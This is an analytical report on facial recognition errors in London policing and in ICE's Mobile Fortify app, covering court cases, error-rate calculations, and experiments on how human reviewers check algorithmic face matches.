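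The figures also can't show how many errors officers missed, because the Met itself decides which alerts were false. Its decision is probably reliable when an officer has seen the person's identity documents, but if nobody has spoken to the person, it rests on the same two pictures that the software compared. Any false alert that everybody believed would be among the 2,067 that the Met counts as correct. Such an error is unlikely among the alerts that led to an arrest, since a mistaken identity would normally be discovered in custody, but more than half of the 2,067 didn't lead to one. An outside auditor would have to check those quickly, before the footage is deleted.

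Officers also get little practice at spotting errors, because there is only about one false alert in every 20 deployments. If people supervise a reliable machine less carefully, as Parasuraman's flight-simulation study suggests, the low error rate could make each remaining error harder to catch.

### What a higher threshold changes

The Met kept its threshold at 0.6 from January 2020 until June 2024, tried 0.62 for two weeks in July 2024 and then moved to 0.64. Between 1 January and 10 September 2024, when the threshold was mostly 0.6, it recorded one false alert for every 33,435 faces, and 2.1% of alerts were false. In the year covered by the annual report, the number of false alerts per face was about a ninth of that, and the percentage of alerts that were false was about a quarter.

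The higher threshold presumably explains much of the improvement, but it may also have caused the system to miss more wanted people, especially those with old or poor pictures on the watchlist. The earlier figures work out to about one correct alert per 720 faces, and the annual report's to one per 1,520, so correct alerts became less than half as frequent. More missed matches could explain this drop, but so could busier locations or different watchlists, and the published totals can't separate these causes. The Met doesn't know how many wanted people walked past without an alert.

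An earlier and much larger improvement must have come mostly from better software, or from a better choice of places and watchlists. South West Londoner reports that 87.5% of alerts were false in 2020, which could mean as few as seven out of eight. That share later fell to 2.1%, but the threshold was already 0.6 in 2020.

The rate of false alerts also rises in proportion to the length of the watchlist, as it does with the size of a photo database. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Met's system on footage from real deployments. At a threshold of 0.6, about one face in 6,000 set off a false alert with a watchlist of 10,000, compared with one in 60,000 with a watchlist of 1,000.

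At the laboratory's rate, a list of 15,500 would produce a false alert for about one face in 3,900, or roughly 800 false alerts in the year when the Met recorded ten. The higher threshold explains some of that gap. But in early 2024, when the Met mostly used the same threshold as the test, its recorded rate of false alerts was also several times lower than the test's. Perhaps the test was harder than ordinary street use, or officers didn't recognise or record every false alert.

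### The same error rate in Croydon and at the stations

Two London pilots had almost identical false alert rates but very different results. One was in Croydon, in south London, where the Met mounted cameras on street fixtures such as lampposts for six months instead of using a van. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports that more than 470,000 people walked past and the system raised one false alert. Q Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* reports that officers spoke to the person and let them go. SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports 173 arrests.

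The British Transport Police, who cover the railways, began a separate trial at London Bridge station on 11 February 2026, according to Public Sector Executive's *British Transport Police launch six month live facial recognition trial*. They later extended it to the Underground (British Transport Police, *BTP expands Live Facial Recognition (LFR) trial into London Underground stations*). By June they had scanned over 330,000 faces, with one false alert and no correct ones (Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations*, 2026). By late September the total had passed 500,000, still with one false match, and the technology had led to no arrests, according to Liang's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (2026).

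| | Croydon | Railway and Underground stations |
|---|---|---|
| Faces scanned | More than 470,000 | More than 500,000 |
| False alerts | 1 | 1 |
| False alert rate | About 0.0002% | About 0.0002% |
| Arrests | 173 | 0 |
| False alert share | At most 0.6% | 100% |

The share for Croydon assumes at least one correct alert per arrest. One error is too few to measure either rate precisely, but the difference in correct alerts is too large to be chance. At Croydon's rate, the stations would have produced about 180 arrests.

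In the false-alert formula, *f* was about the same in both places, but *h*, the share of passers-by who were on the watchlist, seems to have been far lower at the stations. The Met says 61% of the offences linked to the Croydon arrests were committed in Croydon, so many of the people it wanted probably lived or spent time nearby. The transport police were looking for people wanted for serious offences, who had no particular reason to pass through a given station on a given afternoon. Fraser Sampson, a biometrics expert, similarly told the Guardian that results depend on the place, the time of day, the watchlist and who is likely to be there. His remarks appear in Российская газета's *В Лондоне провалом завершились испытания системы распознавания лиц на вокзалах* (2026), a Russian summary of the Guardian's report.

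Another possible explanation is that the cameras were bad at recognising wanted people in a station crowd, which would mean that *a*, rather than *h*, was low. The transport police could test this by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras.

A longer watchlist wouldn't necessarily help. Adding people who never use the station would raise *f* without producing more correct alerts, just as adding distant stolen cars to a plate reader's hot list does. The trial's 18 deployments cost £320,786, or nearly £18,000 each, and the transport police plan to continue.

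### Shaun Thompson's stop

The Met made its best-known error on 23 February 2024, when the threshold was still 0.6. Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people away from violence, walked past cameras near London Bridge. The software matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother's arrest for breaching bail, after he was accused of causing Thompson grievous bodily harm.

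The officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, according to Holgate and Farbey, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he declined to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after looking at his brother's record on the Police National Computer. The judges say a picture of Thompson's passport on his phone allowed the police to confirm his identity.

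Thompson, however, says in Computer Weekly's *UK High Court dismisses facial-recognition judicial review case* that his bank cards and passport "weren't enough" to convince the officers. Both accounts could be right if the officers accepted the passport only after checking the record. The stop lasted over 20 minutes and included a search for scars and tattoos, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight support the appeal*. South West Londoner reports that it lasted 30 minutes.

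Officers were supposed to prevent this by comparing the two pictures, but brothers can share the features an officer would look at. A higher threshold might not have helped either, for the same reason.

Even so, the comparison was partly useful, since it left the officers with doubts. They could have responded by checking the brother's record before detaining anybody. Instead, they made Thompson prove that he was somebody else. The record evidently contained something that helped to tell the two men apart, and officers could probably have looked at it within the first few minutes.

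The Met has since replaced the policy in force that day. The new policy is clearer that an alert isn't grounds for detention, but it doesn't require an officer who doubts a match to check the record first.

### Do false alerts fall mostly on Black people?

Eight of the ten people in the Met's false alerts were Black, according to the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The force replied that the figure was "based on a very small sample size" and that any imbalance was "not statistically significant". Jasleen Chaggar of Big Brother Watch called the 80% figure "disturbing".

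Ten is a small sample, but eight out of ten is also a very uneven result. Whether it could easily be chance depends on how many of the people who passed the cameras were Black. If every face had the same chance of a false alert and the ten errors were independent, the probability of at least eight involving Black people would be:

| Black people's share of the faces scanned | Probability of eight or more out of ten |
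|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 13,000 |
| 30% | 1 in 630 |
| 40% | 1 in 81 |
| 50% | 1 in 18 |

Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if chance would produce it less than one time in 20. By that standard, the Met's statement would be right only if at least about half of the faces belonged to Black people. The share was probably higher than in London as a whole. London Assembly (2026) reports that Zoë Garbett, a Green member of the assembly, found that over half of deployments were in areas with a larger proportion of Black residents than average. That doesn't mean that half the people in the street were Black.

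The force may have used a different comparison, for example one that adjusts for who is on the watchlist. Software is generally more likely to confuse two people of the same sex and ethnic background. If Black people make up a large part of the watchlist, a Black passer-by is more likely to be wrongly matched to somebody on it, even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Adjusting for this would make the software look better, but it would not make a Black passer-by any less likely to be stopped by mistake.

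The Met also relies on a 2023 test by the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant differences by race or gender at a threshold of 0.6. Nobody challenged this finding in court, but nobody directed the judges to the text of the report either. They relied on a description of the test by Lindsey Chiswick, who leads the Met's work on face recognition. The force says later independent testing has also found consistent performance.

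These results apply only to the thresholds the testers used. If the software gives slightly higher scores to pairs of strangers in one group than in another, a low threshold will produce many more false alerts for the first group, and a test will easily detect the difference. At a high threshold, the same test may find no difference because there are so few errors. With one false alert per 60,000 faces, for instance, a test on 100,000 faces would produce only one or two, too few to compare groups. A higher threshold makes errors rarer in every group, but it doesn't prove that the remaining errors fall evenly. The Met's claim that its system is "balanced" applies only at thresholds of 0.6 or above, so a force with a lower setting couldn't rely on it.

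### What the High Court decided

Thompson and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, took the Met to court in May 2024. The force then rewrote its policy and paid Thompson to settle the original claim, so the court never ruled on whether his stop was lawful. The remaining case concerned the new policy.

They argued that it left officers too free to choose where to use the cameras. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, the rules for interfering with privacy, free expression or assembly must be clear enough to prevent arbitrary decisions. The South Wales police had lost on this point in *Bridges* (2020), because their policies didn't make clear who could be on a watchlist or where the cameras could go.

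On 21 April 2026 Holgate and Farbey dismissed the claim. They found that the Met's rules on purpose, people and places, combined with a requirement to refuse any disproportionate deployment, limited officers' choices. The High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) explains that the Convention allows discretion as long as legal rules prevent its arbitrary use.

This was a narrower victory than the Met suggested. Rowley said the ruling confirmed that "we are deploying this technology responsibly and with care", but the judges had stressed that they weren't considering the merits of the technology or how the force used it in practice. Thompson and Carlo hadn't argued that the policy was disproportionate, so the court didn't decide whether 962 arrests justify scanning three million faces. It also didn't rule on whether the Met reuses watchlists in different places, though some lists were exactly the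 same size. It declined to consider permanent cameras like those in Croydon, and heard only what it called "thin submissions" on discrimination. William Page, a legal academic writing for Inforrm, called the failure to develop the discrimination argument a missed opportunity.

The judges wrote that putting people with no connection to the area on a watchlist causes "no more or less intrusion" for innocent people. That is hard to reconcile with the laboratory results they cited, in which a list ten times as long produced ten times as many false alerts. The effect is small, however, because at the Met's recent error rate, halving the list would prevent only about five false alerts a year.

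Thompson said after the ruling that he would appeal, and Big Brother Watch has been raising money to fund the appeal. No decision on an appeal seems to have been reported as of early December 2026. The Met planned to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

### Why few wrongful arrests are known

The Met reports no arrests from false alerts in a year with more than three million scans. In the United States, the ACLU knew of 15 wrongful arrests after face searches as of June 2026. SC Media mentions a man wrongfully arrested over a face match, a case Big Brother Watch has cited in its campaign, but does not give enough detail to show whether a live camera was involved.

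Checking three million faces against a list of about 15,500 takes roughly 49 billion comparisons, as many as a thousand searches of Michigan's database of 49 million photos. Those comparisons produced ten false alerts, whereas the single search that led to Robert Williams returned 243 candidates from each algorithm. The results differ because the Met's threshold lets the system return no match, and because its officers can place the cameras where they will get a clear view of people's faces.

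An error is also easier to discover in the street, because the officer can hear the person's explanation and ask for a document within minutes. Williams, by contrast, spent a night in custody before he had a chance to hold the picture up beside his face.

A live alert suggests that a passer-by is a particular person already wanted by police or a court, usually because of evidence gathered before the cameras were switched on. Of the 962 people arrested, 549 were wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*. If the alert is wrong, a passport or a fingerprint can show that the passer-by is somebody else. Identity documents don't help after a database search, because the police already have the suspect's correct name and need to find out whether he committed the crime. Robert Williams, for example,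 could prove who he was, but that didn't show that he hadn't stolen watches.

Live recognition loses much of this advantage when a person has no documents or refuses to cooperate. Thompson came close to being arrested just by declining a fingerprint scan. A passport can't help somebody whom police should already have taken off the watchlist, because it would confirm the match.

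## Handheld face recognition in US immigration stops

American immigration officers can stop a person first, then photograph their face with a phone and use an app called Mobile Fortify to find out who they are. In London, the alert comes first and leads officers to a person in the street.

Customs and Border Protection (CBP) developed the app. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which makes immigration arrests inside the country, has used it since 20 May 2025, according to the public *AI Use Case Inventory* of their parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). The public learned of the app a month later from leaked emails. One email told ICE's deportation staff to use it to "identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people*.

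### What the app scans and displays

An officer can use the phone's camera to capture a face, fingerprints or an identity document. The app sends a face photo to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, a system for checking travellers at airports and borders. If the service finds no match, the officer can try fingerprints. CBP runs the matching software, which comes from the Japanese company NEC. The phone displays possible matches with biographical details. These can include deportation orders and information about relatives, according to Just Futures Law's *Mobile Fortify* (2026), a fact sheet by a group that opposes the app.

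A face search draws on over 200 million DHS and State Department records, according to an ICE memo quoted in 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*. That is about four times the number of photos Michigan's database held. *Mobile Fortify*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives a figure of more than 270 million for DHS's main biometric database alone, but that database also holds fingerprints. The app's sources include visa and passport photos, so it can search for American citizens as well as foreigners.

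Officers may photograph "someone other than an alien, including U.S. citizens", according to a DHS privacy document quoted in IBTimes UK's *ICE Facial Recognition Tech*. Raw Story's *'Frightening': DHS says people can't refuse scanning by ICE's facial recognition app* quotes the same document as stating that ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline". 404 Media's *You Can't Refuse To Be Scanned by ICE's Facial Recognition App* reports that DHS keeps the photos for 15 years, even those of citizens.

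DHS doesn't seem to have published an official count of scans or of how many returned the wrong person. Without both numbers, nobody outside the department can calculate an error rate.

### Eight months of use before testing was finished

ICE told the inventory's compilers that it "did not train, test, or evaluate" the software and referred them to CBP. The version DHS published in January 2026 listed testing that should have come before deployment as still "in-progress", though officers had been using the app for eight months. The impact assessment, independent review and appeals process were also in progress. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, the department also did not yet have an "appropriate fail-safe that minimizes the risk of significant harm".

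DHS uses a short questionnaire, called a privacy threshold analysis, to decide whether a system needs a full privacy impact assessment. EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025), from a group of civil liberties organisations, points out that the questionnaire for Mobile Fortify found that an assessment was required, but ICE hadn't done one specifically for the app.

Under White House rules, agencies had until 3 April 2026 to complete these steps for AI systems that can seriously affect people's rights, or "safely discontinue" them. DHS classed Mobile Fortify as one of these systems. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) reports that DHS posted an updated inventory only in July, with the missing sections generally filled in. No accuracy results for the app in street conditions seem to be public. In the same update, ICE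 reclassified its number-plate analysis tool as a pilot, a status that can exempt a system from the rules, and deleted the information about its safeguards.

### One woman, two names

The best-documented misidentification happened in Woodburn, Oregon, on 30 October 2025. It became public because the misidentified woman sued, under the initials M-J-M-A-, and the judge ordered the officers involved to testify. Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight* describes their testimony and the judge's findings.

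Officers had gone to an apartment complex before dawn. They chose their locations partly with another app, Elite, which maps people with an "immigration nexus". This term can cover any past contact with the immigration authorities, so the map can include people who came legally and later became citizens. One officer testified that Elite's leads were generally "not accurate". At the complex, the team radioed or messaged number plates to a colleague, who looked up the owners. They saw a man get into a white van, found that its registered owner was on a target list, and followed it without confirming who was driving.

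After the stop, an officer photographed M-J-M-A- and ran the picture through Mobile Fortify. It returned a "similar person", but the officer "wasn't sure if it was her or not". A second search returned a different person.

ICE's face recognition app returned two different names for one woman, so at least one had to be wrong, as with the two men a face search returned in Florence, Kentucky. Her lawyers say both were wrong, and 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice* also reports that neither name was hers.

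The app doesn't seem to have caused her arrest, because she was already in custody when the officer took the first photo. The officer doubted the app, but ICE still drove her to a detention centre in Tacoma, in another state, the same day, and released her only after her lawyers had gone to court. In London, officers who doubted that Shaun Thompson was on their watchlist also held him until he had proved who he was.

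A second search isn't much of a check on the first. It compares the same face with the same records, so a close lookalike could easily be the top match both times, and the officer might take the repeated name as confirmation. Two different names are more informative, since they show that the software can't identify the person.

Newly released footage from the Woodburn operation includes another kind of failure. One of the agents remarks, "Mobile Fortify couldn't find him", according to Truthout's *Newly Released Footage Highlights ICE's Use of Facial Recognition Technology*. That result has several innocent explanations, and so do the others:

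| Result on the phone | Possible explanations | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A name with an immigration record | The right person; the right person with an outdated record; a lookalike | Fingerprints for identity, and a call to the agency that keeps the record for immigration status |
| Different names on different tries | At least one lookalike, often because of a poor photo | Fingerprints, if they are on file |
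| No match | A citizen who has never had a passport; someone who crossed the border undetected; a poor photo | Identity documents, or a better photo |

The judge in Oregon, Mustafa Kasubhai, concluded that nothing short of fingerprinting would have made the officers certain who M-J-M-A- was. Mobile Fortify can scan fingerprints, but it isn't clear whether anyone scanned M-J-M-A-'s before the drive to Tacoma.

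### A match against a birth certificate

Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, says ICE officials told the committee that an apparent match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status. In a statement quoted in Kris Yotam's wiki, he says they also said an officer "may ignore evidence of American citizenship—including a birth certificate" if the app identifies the person as an alien. No written ICE instruction to that effect seems to have become public.

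In its own inventory, DHS says that the app returns "possible matches", which is hard to reconcile with "definitive". It presents the app as a faster way to confirm identities when officers have limited information. DHS doesn't seem to have answered Thompson's point about birth certificates directly. In September 2025, a group of senators asked ICE to stop using the app and to explain how it had tested the app's accuracy (Office of Senator Jeff Merkley, *Wyden, Merkley and Markey Demand ICE Stop Using Mobile Facial Recognition App*, 2025). They wrote again on 3 November because ICE hadn't answered by their deadline.

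Officers can reasonably question a birth certificate, because it has no photo to show that the holder is the person named on it, and people do borrow and forge documents. But a face match can also mislead them about someone's status. The face must belong to the person in the record, and the record must still be correct. Someone who entered on a visa and became a citizen years later could be correctly matched to an old file that still lists them as a foreign national. Kasubhai warned that the data behind the officers' tools could point them to people who were in the country lawfully.

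An officer could also use the document to reduce the risk of a false match, by looking up the name on it and comparing the person's face only with the photo in that record. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly matches two strangers once in 10 million comparisons. A search of 200 million photos would then return 20 false matches on average. With the single comparison, a random stranger carrying someone else's document would pass one time in 10 million, though someone using a relative's papers would have a better chance. The app can already read text from identity documents "to support additional checks", but it isn't clear whether officers use it this way.

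This kind of comparison works best with a passport, since the government has the matching photo on file. A US-born citizen who has never applied for a passport may have only a birth certificate and may not be in the photo databases. If they aren't, any match must be wrong. Under the rule Thompson described, an officer could disregard the birth certificate, the one document that might correct the error.

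### What changes in the street

With Mobile Fortify, the officer who takes the photo also reads the result and may make the arrest. Michigan's search for the Shinola thief involved both an analyst and a supervisor, though the supervisor took only four minutes. No second examiner appears in the accounts of the Woodburn stop. A colleague could look at the phone, but would see the same two faces and would already know that the team had detained somebody.

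Corroborating a match also takes longer than a roadside stop allows. Bank records cleared Angela Lipps in North Dakota, but a lawyer had to produce them. An immigration officer is unlikely to ask for bank records, which would not show citizenship anyway. A call to a relative who can send a photo of a passport, or a search of naturalisation records, would help, but either might take half an hour or more.

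Arrest targets may give officers little reason to identify people carefully. An ICE agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day. Checking someone's identity takes time, and if the person turns out to be a citizen, the team is no closer to its target.

The person in custody then bears the delay. A handcuffed person can't easily search for papers at home, and may not know which name the app returned, which makes the mistake hard to explain. M-J-M-A- also claimed that ICE had denied her adequate access to a lawyer. Until DHS finishes its appeal process, it isn't clear where someone could formally dispute a match other than in court.

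A match made during a stop can't legally justify the stop, so officers must have had grounds beforehand. In ACLU's *Hussen PI Reply* (2026), lawyers for three US citizens stopped in Minnesota accuse officers of "systematically arresting people merely to determine their identity". The government disputes their account of some encounters, saying, for example, that one of the three, Mahamed Eydarus, took part in a voluntary conversation. His lawyers reply that several agents had surrounded him and demanded identification.

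Even when a match is correct, federal immigration law lets officers arrest someone without a warrant only if they also have reason to believe the person is likely to escape before they can get one. The app might show that a woman has overstayed her visa, but not that she would flee while officers got a warrant.

### Courts, Congress and the department in late 2026

In the Oregon case, Kasubhai based a preliminary injunction on that second requirement. Kasubhai issued the injunction, a temporary order that applies while a lawsuit continues, on 4 February 2026 and explained it in a longer opinion on 27 February. The order bars immigration officers in Oregon from making a warrantless arrest unless they have first assessed whether that particular person is likely to escape. It also requires the government to report on such arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's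 *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*.

Agents in Oregon can still arrest people without warrants if there is a likelihood of escape, according to Michigan Public's *ICE can't make warrantless arrests in Oregon unless there's risk of escape* (2026). Truthout's report that they can no longer make warrantless arrests there is too broad. The order doesn't prohibit Mobile Fortify or set a standard for how sure a match must be. Kasubhai found only that the plaintiffs were likely to win.

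Government lawyers argued that a January memo by ICE's acting director, Todd Lyons, had solved the problem by telling agents to assess and document the risk of escape for every warrantless arrest. Kasubhai doubted that the memo matched what officers had been doing. The government appealed in April. On 24 June the judge let the case proceed on behalf of everyone in Oregon arrested in this way or at risk of it (Inside Class Actions' *Class Certification Granted in ICE Warrantless Arrest Lawsuit*, 2026). ICE appealed that decision too, and the plaintiffs' lawyers have asked the appeals court to dismiss the second appeal because ICE hadn't asked for the required permission (Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*). The case was still active in November (Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*), and no ruling on either appeal seems to have been reported as of early December 2026.

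A newer lawsuit concerns DHS's use of pictures of people it hasn't arrested. Three people who had observed immigration operations sued in July 2026, alleging that the department illegally recorded them and then revoked their membership of its trusted traveller programmes, which speed up border checks (Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026)).

Democratic lawmakers have called for limits on the app, according to FedScoop, but Congress doesn't seem to have passed any. The department had removed its own general limits on face recognition before the app was approved, according to *ICE and CBP's Face-Recognition App Can't Actually Verify Who People Are* (2026), the campaign site Ban the Cams' summary of a WIRED investigation.

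ICE is also planning to give a similar app to local police who help with immigration enforcement. An earlier version for local officers, Mobile Identify, disappeared from Google's app store in December 2025. *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported in June that the new app could go to more than a thousand agencies. The new app's privacy document is inconsistent about fingerprints, according to Biometric Update's *ICE plans to give local police facial recognition app for immigration enforcement*. One passage mentions using fingerprints to verify identity, but another says officers submit only face images and related data, such as the phone's location, through the app. If the second passage is right, a local officer with a doubtful match would have to take the person elsewhere for fingerprinting.

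## Experiments on people who check face matches

Police rely on human reviewers to reject wrong face matches. Psychologists have measured how well people do this without help, how much a computer's answer influences them, and how often they notice that the computer is wrong. Most participants were students or paid volunteers, but some were passport officers who check faces for a living.

### How well people match strangers' faces

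People are good at recognising faces they know and much worse at deciding whether two photos show the same stranger. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested this with a task from the Australian Passport Office, which compares each new applicant's photo with those on existing passports to catch people applying under a second name. Software picked the eight faces most similar to the applicant's from a database of more than a million passport photos. In half the lists, the researchers replaced one of the eight with an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to find the applicant or answer that nobody on the list matched.

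The 24 passport officers who review such lists at work were right 48.1% of the time, and 48 untrained people were right 47.6%. The officers had been in the job for eight years on average and checked about 60 lists a day. Half of the lists didn't include the applicant, so somebody who answered "no match" every time would have scored 50% without ever catching a fraud.

Seven specialist examiners, who analyse suspected frauds in detail, scored 69.1%. They overlooked the applicant as often as everybody else did, but they picked the wrong person less often. Avoiding wrong picks is the more valuable skill for police work, since a wrong pick can lead to the arrest of an innocent person. Among all the passport staff, individual scores ranged from 20% to 85% and were unrelated to length of service.

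The software in this test is now old, but better software wouldn't necessarily make the reviewer's job easier. White and colleagues think the lists were hard because the software could choose lookalikes from millions of faces. Participants did slightly better with applicants who weren't white (52% correct, against 48%), although people usually find faces of other ethnicities harder. This fits the explanation, because about three-quarters of Australian passport holders are white, which gave the software more white lookalikes to choose from. The researchers hadn't designed the study to test this, though.

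A police officer in the street has to compare a photo with a live person. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested passport officers on the same task, asking them to compare people with the photos on their ID cards. The officers accepted 14% of the cards that showed somebody else.

### How far a computer's answer moves people

In the passport test, the software chose the faces but didn't indicate which one was right, whereas a live face recognition alert indicates a match.

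Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave 376 volunteers in Maryland a paper survey with 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw the pairs without labels, while the others saw each pair labelled "same person" or "different people", supposedly by a computer or another person. Each pair appeared with both labels in different copies of the survey, so the labels were unrelated to the correct answers. The results below leave out 33 people who misjudged two easy pairs of celebrities.

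| Label | Accepted two different people as the same (*F*) | Accepted two photos of one person as the same (*H*) | Ability to tell the pairs apart (*d′*) | Caution before accepting a match (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19% | 70% | 1.39 | 0.16 |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% | 1.24 | 0.05 |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% | 1.38 | 0.27 |

The last two columns come from signal detection theory, which separates how well people see a difference from how readily they say yes. If *z* converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, then

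*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)  and  *c* = −½ [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

People could tell the faces apart about as well as before (the small differences in *d′* are within the margin of error), but they accepted a weaker resemblance when a pair was labelled "same" (*c* clearly changed). If officers do the same, telling them to look harder may not help much, because they may already be seeing the differences and discounting them. The supposed source of the label made no difference, although more volunteers distrusted other people's judgement (18%) than distrusted a computer's (8%).

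Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, found a larger effect. In each of their experiments, 30 students judged 210 pairs of faces, of which only 15 showed different people. An on-screen label was right for 60% of the pairs, wrong for 20% and "unresolved" for the rest. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels. They told another group that some labels were wrong and asked them to check each pair carefully.

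| Instruction | What the pair showed | Correct with a right label | Correct with "unresolved" | Correct with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels | Same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels | Different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check each pair | Same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check each pair | Different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

When the computer wrongly labelled two people's faces as "same", the students caught slightly fewer than half of the errors. An officer who receives a false alert is in the same position, and policy requires the officer to check the match.

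The computer's answer seems to influence people more when the faces are hard to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022) found this effect with masked faces in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. Dark or blurry security pictures may well have the same effect, but the researchers didn't test that.

### Random scores and criminal records

Police often see more than whether a face matched. The Florida officer who sought Robert Dillon's arrest had a "93% match", and a search of arrest photos can also show a candidate's record. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) randomly assigned such details to candidates.

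In one experiment, 149 people saw a security-camera picture of a robber and three candidates supposedly found by face recognition. None of the candidates was the robber. In one task, the candidates had confidence scores of 98, 90 and 84. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the candidate with a score of 98 as most similar to the robber (4.21 on average) and the one with 84 as least similar (3.20). But when they had to identify the robber, they chose each candidate about equally often. The candidate with the highest score also always came first, so the ratings may partly reflect the order.

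In the other task, one candidate had convictions for similar crimes, one had served in the US Coast Guard, and one had been in prison at the time of the robbery. Of the 84 people who accused somebody, 51% chose the man with the convictions. Another 26% chose the man who had been in prison, even though this gave him a perfect alibi. The researchers suspect that inattentive participants noticed the word "prison" and missed the dates.

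This suggests that a criminal record influences the final choice more than a score does. But the task with scores used only white faces, the task with records used only Black faces, and most participants were white, so the faces could have caused the difference. Only 14% of participants made fewer than two errors in a six-item quiz about what they had seen, so many also paid little attention.

Apart from the bias, the baseline error rate was also high. In the first task, 74% of participants accused an innocent man, and 57% did in the second, although "none of them" was an option.

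### Do people catch the computer's mistakes?

A human check is supposed to make face recognition more accurate than the software alone. *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (Carragher and Hancock, 2022) reports five experiments that tested this with about 600 people in Britain. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces on their own and another 84 after seeing a computer's answer. The real algorithm got every pair right, so the researchers planted errors in the answers participants saw.

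In the first experiment the computer was right 97.6% of the time, and participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, but they would have scored 97.6% by always agreeing with the computer. On average they got about 14 of the 84 pairs wrong, while the computer got two wrong, so they must have rejected around a dozen of its correct answers.

Participants didn't make up for this by catching the computer's errors. When the computer wrongly matched two different people, participants' accuracy on those pairs was 15 percentage points lower than that of people who judged the same pairs without help. In a later experiment, the researchers planted errors on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly on their own, and accuracy still fell.

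The results were more encouraging when the computer was right only 55% of the time. Participants then did about as well as they had alone, even if nobody had told them how often it was wrong. They seem to have noticed that it was unreliable and stopped relying on it.

People who trust the computer more do better when the computer is accurate. Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, went back to 101 participants from the earlier experiments. Those who would choose a computer's help next time had gained 12.9 points from it, compared with 5.6 for those who would choose a person's. A new experiment with 160 people and a computer that was right 95% of the time produced the same pattern. A few participants got every answer right, but the group's average accuracy was still below the computer's. The same trust would be harmful in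 a police system whose alerts are mostly false.

### What an imperfect reviewer does to 100 alerts

A reviewer can be useful without catching every false match. Suppose an officer receives 100 alerts, 20 of them false, and rejects 70% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones. That leaves 6 false alerts and 72 true ones. The share of false alerts falls from 20% to 7.7% (6 out of 78), but the officer lets eight wanted people go.

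The 70% figure is probably too high for alerts, because they always carry the label "same". In Fysh and Bindemann's second experiment, students rejected 48% of wrong "same" labels and 15% of correct ones. A reviewer who rejected alerts at those rates would leave about 10 false alerts and 68 true ones, so 13% of the remaining alerts would be false.

How much the review achieves also depends on how many alerts were false to begin with. If *q* is that share, *r* the proportion of false alerts that the reviewer rejects and *w* the proportion of true ones wrongly rejected, then

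false share after review = *q*(1 − *r*) / (*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)(1 − *w*))

The table shows how the original reviewer (*r* = 0.7, *w* = 0.1) would handle 1,000 alerts. The share of false alerts is roughly the Metropolitan Police's in the first row and Roseville's in the last, although Roseville's dispatchers compare plates, which is easier than comparing faces.

| False alerts before review | False alerts left | True alerts left | False share after review | True alerts lost per false one removed |
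|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.5 | 896 | 0.2% | 28 |
| 200 | 60 | 720 | 7.7% | 0.6 |
| 710 | 213 | 261 | 45% | 0.06 |

When most alerts are false, this reviewer removes many of the errors, but nearly half of the alerts left for officers are still wrong. When very few alerts are false, the reviewer lets 28 wanted people go for each false alert caught. A police force that judges its success by arrests will want its officers to reject fewer alerts than this, and they will then catch fewer errors.

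### When errors are rare

In many experiments half of the pairs show different people, so participants expect to find mismatches, but a real reviewer may go for weeks without seeing one. White and colleagues cite an experiment on photo ID checks in which people were worse at detecting mismatches when only 10% of the pairs were mismatched. In London about one in 208 live face recognition alerts is false, so mismatches are about 20 times rarer there than in that experiment.

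*Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* reports that a computer's answer helps people spot rare mismatches but can also bias them. In London, though, every false alert is a mismatch that the software has already missed.

Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment came closer to a system that officers have learned to trust. Another 30 students saw no wrong labels in the first 140 pairs and got feedback after every answer in the first 70. Wrong labels appeared in the last 70 pairs. On pairs showing different people, accuracy was 39 percentage points lower when the label was wrong than when it was right, compared with 22 points in the second experiment.

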